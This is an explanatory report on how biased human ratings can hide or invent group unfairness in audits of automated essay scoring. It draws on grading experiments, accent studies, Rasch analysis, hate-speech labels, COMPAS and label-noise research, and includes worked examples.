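Raters with a central tendency give too many scores near the middle of the scale. In the small audit, groups A and B had average human scores of 3.60 and 3.20. If those were the deserved averages, raters who moved every score a fifth of the way towards 3 would have produced averages of 3.48 and 3.16. A program that gave every essay the score it deserved would then average 0.12 points above the raters for group A and 0.04 above them for group B. It would seem to favour group A, even though neither the raters nor the program took group into account.

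Halo occurs when a rater's general impression affects scores on criteria that ought to be separate. A rater who is put off by poor spelling may also mark down the argument. This is harmful when one group's essays combine good arguments with weak spelling more often than another's, as essays by second-language writers might.

Differential rater functioning, which Eckes also calls rater bias, means that a rater is harsher or more lenient depending on something identifiable, such as the test taker's group. It is the only one of the four patterns that concerns groups directly. Premise 4 is false when raters are, on balance, harsher or more lenient toward a group. One biased rater is not enough to make it false. If one rater takes 0.2 points off group B's essays, another adds 0.2, and they score equal numbers of them, the group's average doesn't change.

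### The same work with a different author

The cleanest way to test whether graders favor some groups is to give them identical work and change only what they know about its author. Any difference in the average grade must then come from the graders.

Quinn (2020), in *Experimental Evidence on Teachers' Racial Bias in Student Evaluation*, ran an experiment with 1,549 American teachers. Each teacher read a short handwritten story by a second-grade boy about his weekend. The story had two versions, identical except that the boy mentioned his brother Dashawn in one and his brother Connor in the other, names that suggest a Black and a white family. Teachers first rated the story on a seven-point scale from "far below grade level" to "far above grade level". The scale didn't explain what to look for. They then rated the story again with a four-level rubric that covered only how well the writer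 had recounted an event.

| Share of teachers who rated the story | Brother named Dashawn | Brother named Connor |
|---|---|---|
| At grade level or above (vague scale) | 30.6% | 35.3% |
| "Recounts an event with some detail" or better (rubric) | 36.4% | 37.0% |

The gap of 4.7 percentage points on the vague scale is statistically significant, and the gap of 0.6 on the rubric is not. If about half the teachers saw each version, the margin of error on each gap is nearly 5 points, so the rubric result is compatible with no bias or with a bias as large as the one on the vague scale. People often cite the study as evidence that a clear rubric removes bias, but that claim is somewhat stronger than the study can support.

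The two scales also differed in other ways. Quinn acknowledges in Education Next (2021) that the number of points on each scale might have affected the result. Teachers always used the rubric second, and it covered one narrow aspect of the story, whereas the vague scale left them free to consider spelling, grammar or anything else. A scoring company can't always use such a narrow rubric, because a writing test has to reward more than recounting an event.

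Quinn also ran exploratory comparisons of which teachers produced the gap. White teachers were 8 percentage points less likely to rate the Dashawn version at grade level, while teachers of colour showed no gap. Women showed a gap of 7 percentage points, and men showed no significant gap. Teachers' racial attitudes did not predict their grading, whether Quinn measured them by asking how warmly teachers felt towards each group or by timing how quickly they associated Black and white faces with words for competence. Only 675 teachers produced valid results on the timed test, so the study could have missed a weak relationship. Still, these results give testing companies little reason to expect that screening raters' attitudes would identify biased raters.

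*Can Racial Bias in Teachers' Decisions Be Reduced?*, which reports preliminary findings from 2025, describes a French experiment with a different pattern. In it, 631 teachers, some of whom had a rubric, graded an essay and recommended an academic track for its author, whose name suggested either French or North African origin. The teachers gave the essays similar grades whatever the name, but they judged students with North African names to have less potential and discriminated against them in the track recommendations. With about 315 teachers for each origin, the experiment would probably have missed a grading gap smaller than about 0.16 standard deviations. Taken at face value, the result suggests that teachers can grade an essay fairly and still judge its author unfairly, and test raters only do the grading.

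Most earlier experiments found bias in the marks. Malouff and Thorsteinsson (2016), in *Bias in grading*, combined 23 analyses from 20 experiments with 1,935 graders in total. In each experiment, some graders learned something about the student that was irrelevant to the work, such as race, a learning difficulty, an unattractive appearance or poor earlier results. The average effect was 0.36 standard deviations. It did not differ significantly between work by primary school pupils and work by university students, or between types of information.

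An effect of 0.36 can't be compared directly with the 0.10 difference that auditors allow between automated and human averages, because the two numbers use different units. When every grader marks the same piece of work, the standard deviation measures how much graders disagree about it. Auditors use the standard deviation of scores across all test takers, which is larger. On a test where single scores have a reliability of 0.60, disagreement between raters makes up 40% of the variance, so 0.36 in the first unit is 0.36 × √0.40, or about 0.23, in the second. Quinn's gap on the vague scale is about 0.13 in the first unit and 0.08 in the second.

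The average of 0.36 may also be too high. The experiments averaged fewer than 100 graders each, and a simple comparison of that size reaches statistical significance only when the gap is about 0.4 or more. If journals preferred significant results, small experiments that happened to find large gaps would be over-represented. Quinn's experiment was much bigger and found a smaller effect.

### Teachers' grades and blind marks

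Experiments use strangers' work and the scores have no consequences, so to study real grades, economists compare two marks for the same student, one from a teacher who knows the student and one from a marker who doesn't. Lavy (2008), in *Do Gender Stereotypes Reduce Girls' or Boys' Human Capital Outcomes?*, used Israeli school-leaving exams, in which students get one score from their own school and another from outside examiners who don't see their names. The school scores were less favourable to boys than the blind scores in every subject.

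The calculation is

leniency towards B = (teacher − blind mark, average in B) − (teacher − blind mark, average in A)

This comparison works like a fairness audit, except that it tests the teacher instead of the program and uses the blind mark as the reference. Like an audit, it can't show which of the two marks is wrong.

In *Discrimination in Grading*, Bredtmann, Otten and Vonnahme (2026) applied the method to nationally representative surveys of German pupils in grades 4 and 9, with 92,937 pupils for German and 81,022 for mathematics. They classed pupils as minority if they or at least one parent were born abroad. On standardised tests, whose markers knew nothing about the pupils, minority pupils scored 0.62 standard deviations below other pupils in German and 0.46 below in mathematics. The gaps in teachers' grades were only 0.36 and 0.26, so teachers graded minority pupils generously relative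 to their test scores.

Several things other than favouritism could have narrowed the gap:

- **Different classes.** Minority pupils more often sat in classes or schools where teachers graded everyone leniently. Bredtmann and colleagues attribute about half of the narrowing to this.
- **Different skills.** The German test covered reading and listening. School grades give equal weight to written exams and to taking part in class, so a pupil can deserve a better grade than test score.
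- **Obstacles in the test.** Pupils with weak German may do worse on a timed test than their knowledge warrants. Bredtmann and colleagues (2024), in an earlier version of the paper, found that this explained some of the narrowing, but it persisted among pupils who were born in Germany and spoke only German at home.
- **Units.** The researchers measured both marks in standard deviations. If grades reflect many things besides achievement, such as how strict a class's teacher is, they spread out more, and every group's gap shrinks when expressed in standard deviations.

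Comparing classmates with the same test score avoids some of these problems. Minority pupils' grades in German were then only 0.03 standard deviations higher, or 0.10 higher after a correction for random error in the test. This modest advantage doesn't seem to be specifically about ethnicity. Majority pupils whose parents had little education also got better grades from teachers than their test scores implied, by 0.17 standard deviations in German. The narrowing for minority pupils was larger among German teachers who said they demanded significantly less of weaker pupils (0.32, compared with 0.18 for other teachers). So some teachers probably make allowances for pupils they see as disadvantaged.

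Random error in the blind mark can reverse the result. *New Findings on Racial Bias in Teachers' Evaluations of Student Achievement* (Zhu, 2024) used records of all public school students in grades 3 to 8 in North Carolina from 2007 to 2013. Near the end of each year, before seeing results from the state's multiple-choice tests, teachers rated each student's mastery of mathematics and reading from 1 to 4. These ratings had no direct consequences for teachers or students. Black students were less likely than white classmates with the same test score to get a rating of 3 or 4, by 0.4 percentage points in mathematics and 2.0 points in reading.

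Random error distorts this comparison, as it does the conditional comparison of automated scores. It makes accurate teachers look harsh on the group with the lower average, here Black students. To measure this effect, Zhu simulated teachers with no bias and added as much random error to the test scores as North Carolina had reported for mathematics. The simulated teachers appeared to be 5.7 points less likely to rate Black students as proficient.

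To correct for the error, Zhu used a second test score for each student, such as the previous year's score or the score in the other subject. Luck on one test has little to do with luck on another, so what the two scores have in common mostly reflects achievement. After this correction, teachers were 1.8 to 2.7 points *more* likely to rate Black students as proficient in mathematics than white students with the same achievement, and 0.6 to 3.2 points more likely in reading. The ranges cover five choices of second score.

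Zhu offers two main explanations. The tests may be biased against Black students, in which case the teachers' ratings are more accurate than the blind marks, or teachers may inflate their ratings of Black students because they think this is the socially acceptable thing to do. The records aren't enough to tell which is right. However, teachers rated poorer students lower than others with the same scores, which is evidence against the idea that they were simply making allowances for hardship.

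Correcting for test error doesn't always reverse the finding. Zhu notes that in a Brazilian study by Botelho and colleagues, the correction halved the apparent bias against Black students but did not remove it. Grading bias may really differ between countries, so a finding about teachers in one school system is weak evidence about raters in another.

### Raters who recognise an accent

Raters in a speaking test hear a test taker's accent even if the testing company hides the person's name. Most of the research on trained raters and group differences concerns accent.

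Winke, Gass and Myford (2013), in *Raters' L2 background as a potential source of bias in rating oral performance*, asked whether raters favour accents they know. Their 107 raters scored 432 recordings from the TOEFL speaking test, made by 24 native speakers each of Spanish, Chinese and Korean. Most of the raters had studied one of these languages. Those who had learned Spanish or Chinese were significantly more lenient with native speakers of the language they had learned. The researchers reported no such effect for Korean. According to Winke and colleagues' 2011 report on the study for ETS, the raters had four hours of training, and only some of them showed the effect.

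In *Assessing Speakers of World Englishes* (Wei, 2017), ten Chinese, ten Indian and ten American raters scored TOEFL speaking answers by Chinese and Indian test takers. On a scale from 1 to 4, Chinese raters gave Chinese test takers 0.09 points more than the Indian and American raters did. Indian raters did not favour Indian test takers.

Other studies found no such differences. In *How Do Raters From India Perform in Scoring the TOEFL iBT Speaking*, Xi and Mollaun (2009) trained and certified 26 raters from India, who then scored both Indian and other test takers as well as ETS's regular raters did. In *Investigating a shared-dialect effect between raters and candidates in English speaking tests*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2023) had ten Cantonese-speaking and ten Mandarin-speaking raters score 80 Chinese candidates and found no sign that raters favoured candidates who shared their dialect,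 though some raters said in interviews that they had noticed the accents.

Carey and Szocs, in *Revisiting raters' accent familiarity in speaking tests*, gave 100 experienced raters recordings of speakers with Brazilian or Papua New Guinean accents, with or without video. Raters found speakers easier to understand when they could see them, and this mattered more than whether they knew the accent. A programme that scores some candidates from video and others from sound alone could therefore create a gap between groups even if no rater is prejudiced.

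For an audit, the average bias of the whole rater pool matters more than the bias of any one kind of rater. If a tenth of the raters are Chinese and each gives Chinese test takers 0.09 points too much, those test takers' average score rises by only 0.009 points. If the company hires all its raters in China, the average rises by 0.09 points, or about 0.12 standard deviations on a four-point test with a standard deviation of 0.74.

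Untrained raters are much more erratic. In *The effect of training and rater differences on oral proficiency assessment* (2019), 82 untrained people scored 112 TOEFL speaking samples, and their backgrounds and attitudes partly explained about 20% of the variance in their scores. The best predictor was whether the rater was a native speaker of English. A short online training session greatly reduced these influences among the harshest and most lenient raters, at least in the short run.

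Training is less effective when raters disagree about what deserves credit. Wei gave half of the raters a special session on features of Chinese and Indian English that are normal in those varieties. These raters became more consistent with themselves but differed more from one another in strictness than raters with the usual training. Their spoken explanations of their decisions showed that they all recognised the features better, but only some thought that people should use them in a high-stakes test. Knowing more about accents did not resolve this disagreement about the construct.

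In large-scale data, supervised raters' scores differ between groups for unclear reasons. Kwako, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Does BERT Exacerbate Gender or L1 Biases in Automated English Speaking Assessment?*, studied 15,000 American school pupils learning English. Trained and monitored raters had scored their spoken answers. The researchers grouped pupils by their reading, writing and listening results, then compared the speaking scores of pupils in the same band who had different first languages. In grades 9 to 12, speakers of the nine other languages differed from Spanish speakers by an average of about 0.2 standard deviations, with some groups scoring higher and others lower. In grades 2 and 3 the differences were weak.

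Raters who react to accents could produce this pattern, but so could real differences in skill. For example, pupils who learned English from textbooks abroad may read it better than they speak it. Kwako and colleagues list differences in curriculum, culture and question difficulty as other possible causes. Rater bias could also be larger than the 0.2, because a group's better speaking could offset a bias against it.

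### Finding biased raters with many-facet Rasch analysis

Winke and colleagues and Wei both used many-facet Rasch analysis, the standard statistical tool for finding raters who treat groups differently. It models each score as the outcome of a contest between the test taker's ability and everything that makes a high score harder to get. In its usual form,

ln(Pₖ ÷ Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that a rater gives the score k rather than k − 1, where Pₖ and Pₖ₋₁ are the probabilities of those two scores. On the right, θ is the test taker's ability, δ the difficulty of the task, α the rater's severity, and τₖ the difficulty of the step from k − 1 to k.

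Suppose θ is 1 and δ and τₖ are both 0. With a strict rater whose α is 0.5, the right side is 0.5 and the odds are about 1.65 to 1, so the rater chooses the higher of the two scores 62% of the time. With a lenient rater whose α is −0.5, the odds are about 4.5 to 1, so the rater chooses the higher score 82% of the time. A computer program estimates all the values together from thousands of scores, and the testing organisation can then adjust a test taker's result if the rater was strict.

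To look for differential rater functioning, the analyst adds a term φ for each combination of rater and group:

ln(Pₖ ÷ Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − φ − τₖ

If a rater is harsher towards Spanish speakers than the rater's general severity would predict, φ is positive for that rater and Spanish speakers. Winke and colleagues used φ to show that some raters were lenient towards one group in particular, not just lenient in general.

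The method can't detect a bias that all the raters share. Suppose every rater is harsher towards group B by the same amount c. Then for each person in group B,

θ − (α + c) = (θ − c) − α

The left side describes able test takers scored by biased raters, and the right side describes less able test takers scored by fair ones. Both predict the same scores, so no amount of data can distinguish them. In practice the analyst makes the φ values for each group average zero, which assumes that the pool as a whole is fair. The raters' harshness then lowers the estimates of group B's ability.

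If only some raters are biased, the results can lead a supervisor to retrain the wrong ones. Suppose that nine out of ten raters are too harsh on group B by 0.3 units, the tenth is fair, and all ten score equally many of the group's essays. The average harshness is 0.27, which the analysis treats as zero. The nine biased raters then appear too harsh by only 0.03, which is too little to notice, while the fair rater appears too lenient by 0.27.

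The findings about accents also only compare raters with one another. Wei's Chinese raters gave Chinese speakers 0.09 points more than the American and Indian raters did. They may have favoured people who sounded familiar. They may equally have understood speech that the other raters missed, in which case the other raters' scores were too low. Eckes calls a comparison among raters an internal frame of reference. An external one uses benchmark scores that experts have agreed on, as check papers do.

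Researchers have begun to include language models in these analyses as if they were raters. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), a language model and a human expert scored school writing on several criteria. Overall, the model was about as strict as the expert and agreed well with the expert's scores, but it was more lenient on the development of ideas and stricter on language conventions such as grammar and spelling.

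With only two raters, a model and an expert, researchers can compare each only with the other. They can describe the same data as showing that the model is lenient on ideas or that the expert is severe, depending on which one they trust. The difference could still matter for groups. If the model replaced the expert, a group whose essays had good ideas and unconventional grammar would gain marks for ideas and lose them for grammar, and the net effect would depend on how much each criterion counted.

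### Offensive posts and African American English

Content moderation is a case where raters see only a text and its dialect affects their judgment. Programs that detect abusive posts are trained on posts that people have labelled. Sap and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that in widely used collections of labelled tweets, signs of African American English were correlated with labels such as "offensive". Programs trained on these collections were up to twice as likely to label tweets by African Americans offensive as tweets by others.

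The correlation alone doesn't show that the labels were wrong, since the tweets could have differed in content. Sap and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which annotators judged tweets with or without being told about the dialect. Annotators told that a tweet was probably in African American English were significantly less likely to call it offensive. The words were the same for everyone, so the information about dialect must have changed the judgment.

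In the grading experiments, information about the author usually led to unfair marks, which hiding it could prevent. In the annotation experiment, however, the annotators without this information were harsher. They may have read a friendly use of a word in one dialect as an insult in their own. The annotators who had the information might also have held back for fear of seeming prejudiced, as Zhu suspects some teachers do, so we can't tell from the experiment which labels were right. But it does show that raters can treat groups differently without knowing anyone's name or race.

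Sap and colleagues (2022) found in *Annotators with Attitudes* that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. In Quinn's experiment, by contrast, teachers' attitudes did not predict their marks. One possible reason for the difference is that the annotators answered a very open question without a shared rubric, and whether a post is offensive is more a matter of opinion than whether a child has told a story in detail.

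### How far the results apply to supervised raters

Studies that compare teachers' grades with blind marks are the least informative about test raters. A teacher may make allowances for a struggling pupil after knowing them for months, but a rater who sees one anonymous essay can't. The direction of the bias may not carry over to test raters either. Bredtmann and colleagues note that experiments on essay and exam grading typically find discrimination against minority students, apart from a study by van Ewijk that found none, while comparisons with blind marks give mixed results. Raters of anonymous essays are more like the graders in the experiments because they don't know the writers.

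Quinn's experiment is the closest match because the clue to the author's race was inside the story. Quinn thinks the results may apply better to state writing exams, the SAT and the GRE than to ordinary classrooms, since raters there also read anonymous essays that can reveal the writer's background. Supervised raters are better placed than Quinn's teachers because they have trained on the rubric, which the teachers first saw on the screen, and because check papers catch raters who depart from it. But many essay rubrics ask for one overall judgment, which leaves more room for an impression to affect the score than a question about recounting an event does.

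Names are probably a minor problem for supervised raters, because essays rarely contain them and the measured effect was small even on a vague scale. Accent and dialect are harder to dismiss, because they are present throughout the answer and raters can't ignore them without ignoring part of what they are supposed to judge. The training studies suggest that a few hours of practice removes much of the effect of raters' backgrounds but doesn't settle whether raters should deduct marks for features of someone's English.

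The remaining uncertainty is large compared with the biases auditors try to detect. An experiment like Quinn's, with one essay per grader, would need about 3,100 graders to reliably detect a bias of 0.10 standard deviations. A testing company could use far fewer because each of its raters scores hundreds of answers. It could mix pairs of essays that differ only in dialect into the raters' ordinary work, give each rater one version from each pair, and compare the scores.

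## What happens when the human scores are biased

Experiments rarely tell an auditor how biased a particular pool of raters is, but arithmetic can show what any given bias would do to an audit. It starts from the identity in the first section,

M − H = (M − D) − (H − D)

which holds for a group's average scores as well as for a single essay. The auditor sees only the left side, so a gap of zero means that the program and the raters are wrong by the same average amount, which could be nothing or half a point.

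### Four programs and one biased pool of raters

In this invented example, groups A and B write equally good essays, and both deserve an average of 3.0. Raters give group A the right scores but take 0.3 points off every essay from group B, so group B averages 2.7. The scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, so the customary limit of 0.10 standard deviations is 0.08 points. Four programs score group A correctly and differ only in how they score group B.

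| Program | Average score, group B | Automated minus human (what the auditor sees) | Automated minus deserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the raters | 2.70 | 0 | −0.30 |
| Scores everyone correctly | 3.00 | +0.30 | 0 |
| Has half the raters' bias | 2.85 | +0.15 | −0.15 |
| Is harsher than the raters | 2.55 | −0.15 | −0.45 |

The copying program passes with a perfect result. The accurate program's result is almost four times the limit, and the auditor reports that it favours group B. The auditor reports the same of the half-biased program, which is actually too harsh on group B, though less so than the raters. The auditor correctly flags the harsher program but measures its bias as 0.15 points instead of the true 0.45.

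To pass, a program has to give group B an average between 2.62 and 2.78, which means scoring the group's essays an average of 0.22 to 0.38 points lower than they deserve. A developer who adjusts the accurate program until it passes will add the bias that the audit was supposed to find.

More elaborate measures have the same problem because they also use the human score. Among essays with the same human score, group B's deserve 0.3 points more. The accurate program scores them that much higher, so it fails the conditional comparison at every score level. Its squared error against the raters is also 0.09 larger in group B, so it looks less accurate for that group.

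Standardising the scores makes the result more confusing. It subtracts each set's own average, and the raters' average is too low because they under-scored group B. If the groups are the same size, the raters' average is 2.85, which puts group A 0.15 above it and group B 0.15 below. The accurate program gives both groups an average of 3.0, which is also its overall average. The auditor then gets −0.19 standard deviations for group A and +0.19 for group B, so the program seems to under-score group A, even though both it and the raters scored that group's essays correctly.

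The split depends on the size of the groups. If group B makes up 10% of test takers, the figures are about −0.04 for group A and +0.34 for group B. If group B makes up 90%, they are −0.34 and +0.04, and the auditor would conclude that the program is unfair to group A and fine for group B. The two figures differ by 0.38 in every case, so comparing the groups with each other is safer than comparing each one with zero.

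### How a program learns the raters' bias

A program trained on human scores learns the average score raters gave essays with particular features. It can pick up a bias against group B without data on who belongs to it, as long as some feature is more common in that group's essays.

Suppose a certain spelling pattern has nothing to do with quality but occurs in 80% of group B's essays and 20% of group A's. The raters recognise group B from other clues and take off their usual 0.3 points. If the groups are the same size, 80% of the essays with the pattern come from group B, so these essays have lost an average of 0.24 points. Essays without it have lost 0.06. A program that measures quality perfectly but also uses this feature will subtract the same amounts:

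| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Deserved average | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Raters' average | 3.00 | 2.70 |
| Program's average | 2.90 | 2.80 |
| Gap that the auditor sees | −0.10 | +0.10 |

The program has picked up roughly a third of the raters' bias. It scores group B 0.20 points too low, but an auditor who compares its scores with the human scores sees a slight advantage for group B, just over the allowed limit. If the developers add features that identify group B more reliably, the program will predict the raters' scores better and its audit results will improve, but its scores for group B will become even harsher.

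A scoring engine is likely to copy its raters' biases when the same raters supply the scores for training and for the audit. In *The Influence of Rater Effects in Training Sets on the Psychometric Quality*, Wind, Wolfe and colleagues (2018) used data from a large writing test and found that scoring engines may replicate rater effects, such as severity, in their training scores. In *Computational Psychometrics for Digital-First Assessments*, a chapter on the Duolingo English Test, LaFlair et al. warn that a model will probably reflect its graders' habits, such as avoiding extreme scores.

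Some kinds of rater bias affect automated scores more than others. Iverson (2017), in *Impact of Rater Bias on Essay Grade Population Invariance*, simulated raters with individual biases and drew samples of their scores, as a developer would to build a scoring program. The amount of bias did not directly affect how accurately the samples recovered test takers' ability, possibly because biases peculiar to individual raters, unlike shared ones, partly cancel out in a large sample. However, the two statistical models of rater bias that Iverson tried gave drastically different amounts of error.

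A study of medical images shows how much a shared source can distort an audit. In *False Confidence*, Juni, Feragen and Parikh (2026) tested a program that outlines vertebrae and discs on neck scans. Experts had outlined about 40% of the scans in the dataset, and a program trained on those outlines had outlined the rest. On 76 scans with expert outlines, the researchers judged the same predictions twice, once against the experts' outlines and once against those of another program trained on expert outlines from the same dataset.

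| | Expert reference | Automated reference |
|---|---|---|
| Average overlap with the reference (1 is perfect) | 0.897 | 0.973 |
| Gap between the best and worst age groups | 0.027 | 0.006 |
| Typical spread of scores within a group | 0.058 | 0.014 |
| Statistically significant group differences, out of 63 tests | 0 | 11 |

The two programs had learned from overlapping data and made similar mistakes. Comparing them with each other hid those mistakes, so accuracy looked better than it was and the gap between age groups shrank. But the scores varied much less, so the tiny remaining gap became statistically significant. A shared source can produce a false alarm as well as false reassurance, and an auditor who reports the size of a gap is less likely to be misled than one who reports only its significance. A testing company would run the same risk if it checked a new scoring program against the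 scores of an old one that had learned from the same raters.

An automated reference can also exaggerate a gap. Juni and colleagues cite earlier work on breast scans in which a reference biased against one group made a real disparity look larger. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025), also on breast scans, calls the general problem the "biased ruler" effect and reports that programs trained on biased labels amplified the bias.

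### Removing suspect scores

If developers could remove the biased scores before training, the program would have less bias to learn. In *Automated Essay Scoring in the Presence of Biased Ratings* (2018), Amorim, Cançado and Veloso tried this with 1,840 essays written by Brazilian high-school students for a national exam. One rater had scored each essay on five aspects of writing and added a comment to justify the scores.

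The researchers looked for bias in the raters' comments. A linguist compiled five lists of Portuguese expressions that suggest subjectivity, such as "absolutely" or "with regret", and the researchers measured how close each comment's wording was to each list. They then grouped the essays by how far a scoring model's score was from the rater's, and found the typical pattern of wording for each group. They suspected bias in the essays whose comments were furthest from their group's pattern, and dropped some of those essays from the training data.

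They tested the retrained models on ordinary essays with one rater's score each, and also on 50 essays to which three expert linguists, with unlimited time, had given similar scores. These are the results for the best of the five types of model, in quadratic weighted kappa:

| Share of essays removed from training | Agreement with ordinary raters | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.446 | 0.521 |
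| 10% | 0.393 | 0.544 |
| 30% | 0.386 | 0.571 |
| 50% | 0.382 | 0.560 |

The other four types of model followed the same pattern. Removing suspect scores made every model worse when tested against the ordinary raters' scores, but when tested against the experts' scores, every model improved until the researchers had removed 30% or 40% of the essays. A developer who had only the ordinary scores would have abandoned the method after the first attempt.

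The study is weaker evidence about bias against groups of students, because Amorim and colleagues use "bias" to mean subjective language in raters' comments and did not compare groups. The expert set is also small, and it contains only essays on which the experts agreed, which are probably easier to score. Losing training data could explain part of the fall in agreement with the ordinary raters, but it can't explain the rise in agreement with the experts.

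Another approach is to correct suspect labels instead of removing them. Oliveira e Silva, Soares and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness*, took public datasets whose labels they assumed to be correct and changed some labels to favour one group. They then applied six automatic correction methods and trained models on the original, corrupted and corrected labels. The method that restored the most original labels produced models hardly any fairer or more accurate than those trained on the corrupted labels. Another method reduced discrimination the most but also reduced accuracy. When used to correct the test labels as well, three of the methods made models look more accurate than they were.

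Methods that look for labels that don't fit the rest of the data work best when only some of a group's labels are wrong. If raters take 0.3 points off every essay from group B, no score in that group stands out from the others. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) reports that an audit without clean labels remained effective when bias was moderate, and describes its measures as indicators of possible bias, not estimates of the true error.

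### Language models that never saw the scores

A language model that marks from a rubric hasn't learned this pool's habits, but it may have biases from the other text it was trained on. In the example, a model that takes 0.1 points off group B's essays would appear to favour group B by 0.2 when compared with the human scores. One that takes off 0.5 would appear to be only 0.2 too harsh.

A gap of zero is somewhat stronger evidence of fairness for a language model that wasn't trained on the raters' scores than for a program that was. The trained program would probably show a small gap however biased the raters were. The language model would show none only if it shared the raters' bias or if neither was biased. A shared bias is plausible, though, because people with the same attitudes as the raters wrote much of the text the model learned from.

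The raters' bias can also return through the choice of prompt. Developers often try several prompts and keep the one that agrees best with human scores. If two prompts are otherwise identical, but one copies the raters' 0.3-point deduction from group B's essays, that prompt's average squared error against the raters is 0.045 lower when the groups are the same size. This difference is small compared with the random error in most human scores, but it always favours the biased prompt.

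*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) found that models differed from the human consensus mainly in how strict they were, and that some would substantially undervalue students' work unless their scores were corrected. It also describes a model that didn't share the human raters' tendency to reward longer essays. If group B wrote shorter essays of equal quality, such a model would look lenient towards group B compared with the human scores, even though it was right to ignore length. A defender of the raters could answer that longer essays often develop their ideas more fully, and comparing the two sets of scores wouldn't show which side was right.

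Researchers have started to describe the models' own scoring tendencies. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examines language models for severity, halo effects and different treatment of groups, as psychometricians do with human raters. It argues that when scores decide placement or who passes, these effects matter more for fairness than whether the model ranks essays in the same order as humans.

### Arrests as a stand-in for offences

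The same problem is easier to see in criminal justice. American courts use COMPAS, a commercial tool, to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants than for white ones, meaning that it rated a larger share of the Black defendants who were not rearrested as high risk. Its false negative rate, the share of rearrested defendants it had rated low risk, was higher for white defendants. Critics of the report replied that the tool was calibrated, so that a given score corresponded to about the same chance of rearrest for both groups.

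Both sides measured rearrest, but the courts want to know about reoffending. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, note that surveys suggest white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, while Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for doing so. Arrest records may therefore understate white defendants' offending, much as a biased rater may understate the quality of group B's essays.

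To simplify the problem, Fogliato and colleagues assumed that police never arrest anyone who has not offended and that they catch every Black defendant who reoffends. They also assumed that a share of white defendants, α, reoffended without being caught. They assumed nothing about how COMPAS had rated these hidden reoffenders, so their theorem gives a range in which each true error rate for white defendants must lie. One end of each range is the error rate if COMPAS rated all the hidden reoffenders as high risk, and the other is the rate if it rated them all as low risk.

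They worked through the case of α = 0.12, which makes white defendants' true reoffending rate equal to the rate recorded for Black defendants. The observed error rates for white defendants were 0.23 (false positive) and 0.48 (false negative). To see the arithmetic, take 1,000 white defendants, of whom police rearrested 400, and add 120 hidden reoffenders:

| How the tool rated the 120 hidden reoffenders | True false positive rate | True false negative rate |
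|---|---|---|
| All high risk | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| 52% high risk, as for the reoffenders whom police caught | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| All low risk | 0.29 | 0.60 |

Fogliato and colleagues found that for most ratings of the hidden reoffenders, the gaps in error rates were even larger than the observed ones. Some people had explained the observed gaps as a by-product of different reoffending rates, which suggested that the gaps might disappear if the rates were equal.

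The formulas show why the gaps can't both shrink. The white false positive rate rises towards the higher Black rate only if the tool rated less than 23% of the hidden reoffenders as high risk, but the white false negative rate falls towards the lower Black rate only if it rated more than 52% of them that way.

The defence of COMPAS was fragile too. With α at 0.04, the tool could fail a standard calibration test, depending on who the hidden reoffenders were, and at 0.07 it might fail whoever they were. In another test, 20 hidden reoffenders were enough to make it fail if they all had a score of 8 out of 10. Fogliato and colleagues also built a risk tool from Pennsylvania sentencing data that seemed to overestimate the risk of white offenders. With α at 0.03, this tool could be calibrated, so a small difference in the chance of arrest could explain all of the apparent bias.

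### Equal error rates on biased labels

*Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2021) shows that when human labels are wrong more often for one group than for another, a program can have equal error rates for the two groups when judged by those labels but substantially different error rates when judged by the truth.

Imagine that essays simply pass or fail. Raters wrongly fail 5% of the deserving essays in group A and 25% in group B. The program passes 80% of the essays that raters passed and 20% of those that they failed, in both groups, so it looks perfectly even-handed. If it can recognise a deserving essay only through what raters thought of it, the true pass rates for deserving essays are

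group A: 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.77

group B: 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.65

Wang and colleagues prove the general rule that, under this assumption, the hidden gap equals the difference between the raters' error rates for the two groups multiplied by the difference between the program's two pass rates. Here, that is (0.25 − 0.05) × (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.12. A program that matched the raters more closely, with pass rates of 0.95 and 0.05, would have a gap of 0.18, so closer agreement with biased raters makes the unfairness worse. If the raters have the same error rates for both groups and the program has equal error rates on their labels, the gap is zero.

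The assumption is strong, because a program reads the essay and may recognise quality that the raters missed. It fails even in an example from the same paper, where group A's labels are all correct and a quarter of group B's are wrong. The classifier accepts half of the cases labelled positive in each group, but it accepts 1/2 of the truly positive cases in group A and 2/3 in group B. The formula would give group B only 5/12, about 42%. The example supports the broad claim that equality on biased labels doesn't guarantee true equality, but it also shows that the hidden gap can go in the opposite direction from the formula's prediction.

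Forcing a program to look equal on biased labels can also do direct harm. Wang and colleagues took a public census dataset, flipped 30% of the women's labels at random, and trained a classifier to accept positive cases at the same rate for both sexes. Its accuracy fell from 92% to 88% for women and from 80% to 73% for men, though the men's labels were untouched. It met the target largely by accepting almost everyone, including 84% of the men it should have rejected, up from 47%.

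### Reporting how much bias would overturn a verdict

An auditor who doesn't know how biased the raters are can still work out how biased they would have to be for the verdict to be wrong. Statisticians call this a sensitivity analysis. Fogliato and colleagues did it for arrests, and average essay scores make it simpler. The identity can be rearranged as

program's harshness towards B = raters' harshness towards B − (gap in B − gap in A)

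where each gap is the average automated score minus the average human score, and harshness towards B means harshness compared with group A. Suppose the auditor tolerates a harshness or leniency of up to 0.08 points. In the small audit from the first section, the gap was −0.16 in group B and +0.04 in group A, a difference of −0.20. The table shows what the auditor could report for this and two other results.

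| Gap in B minus gap in A | Verdict if the raters are fair | Rater bias that would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| −0.20 | Program too harsh on B | Raters too lenient on B by at least 0.12 |
| 0 | Program fair | Raters too harsh or too lenient on B by more than 0.08 |
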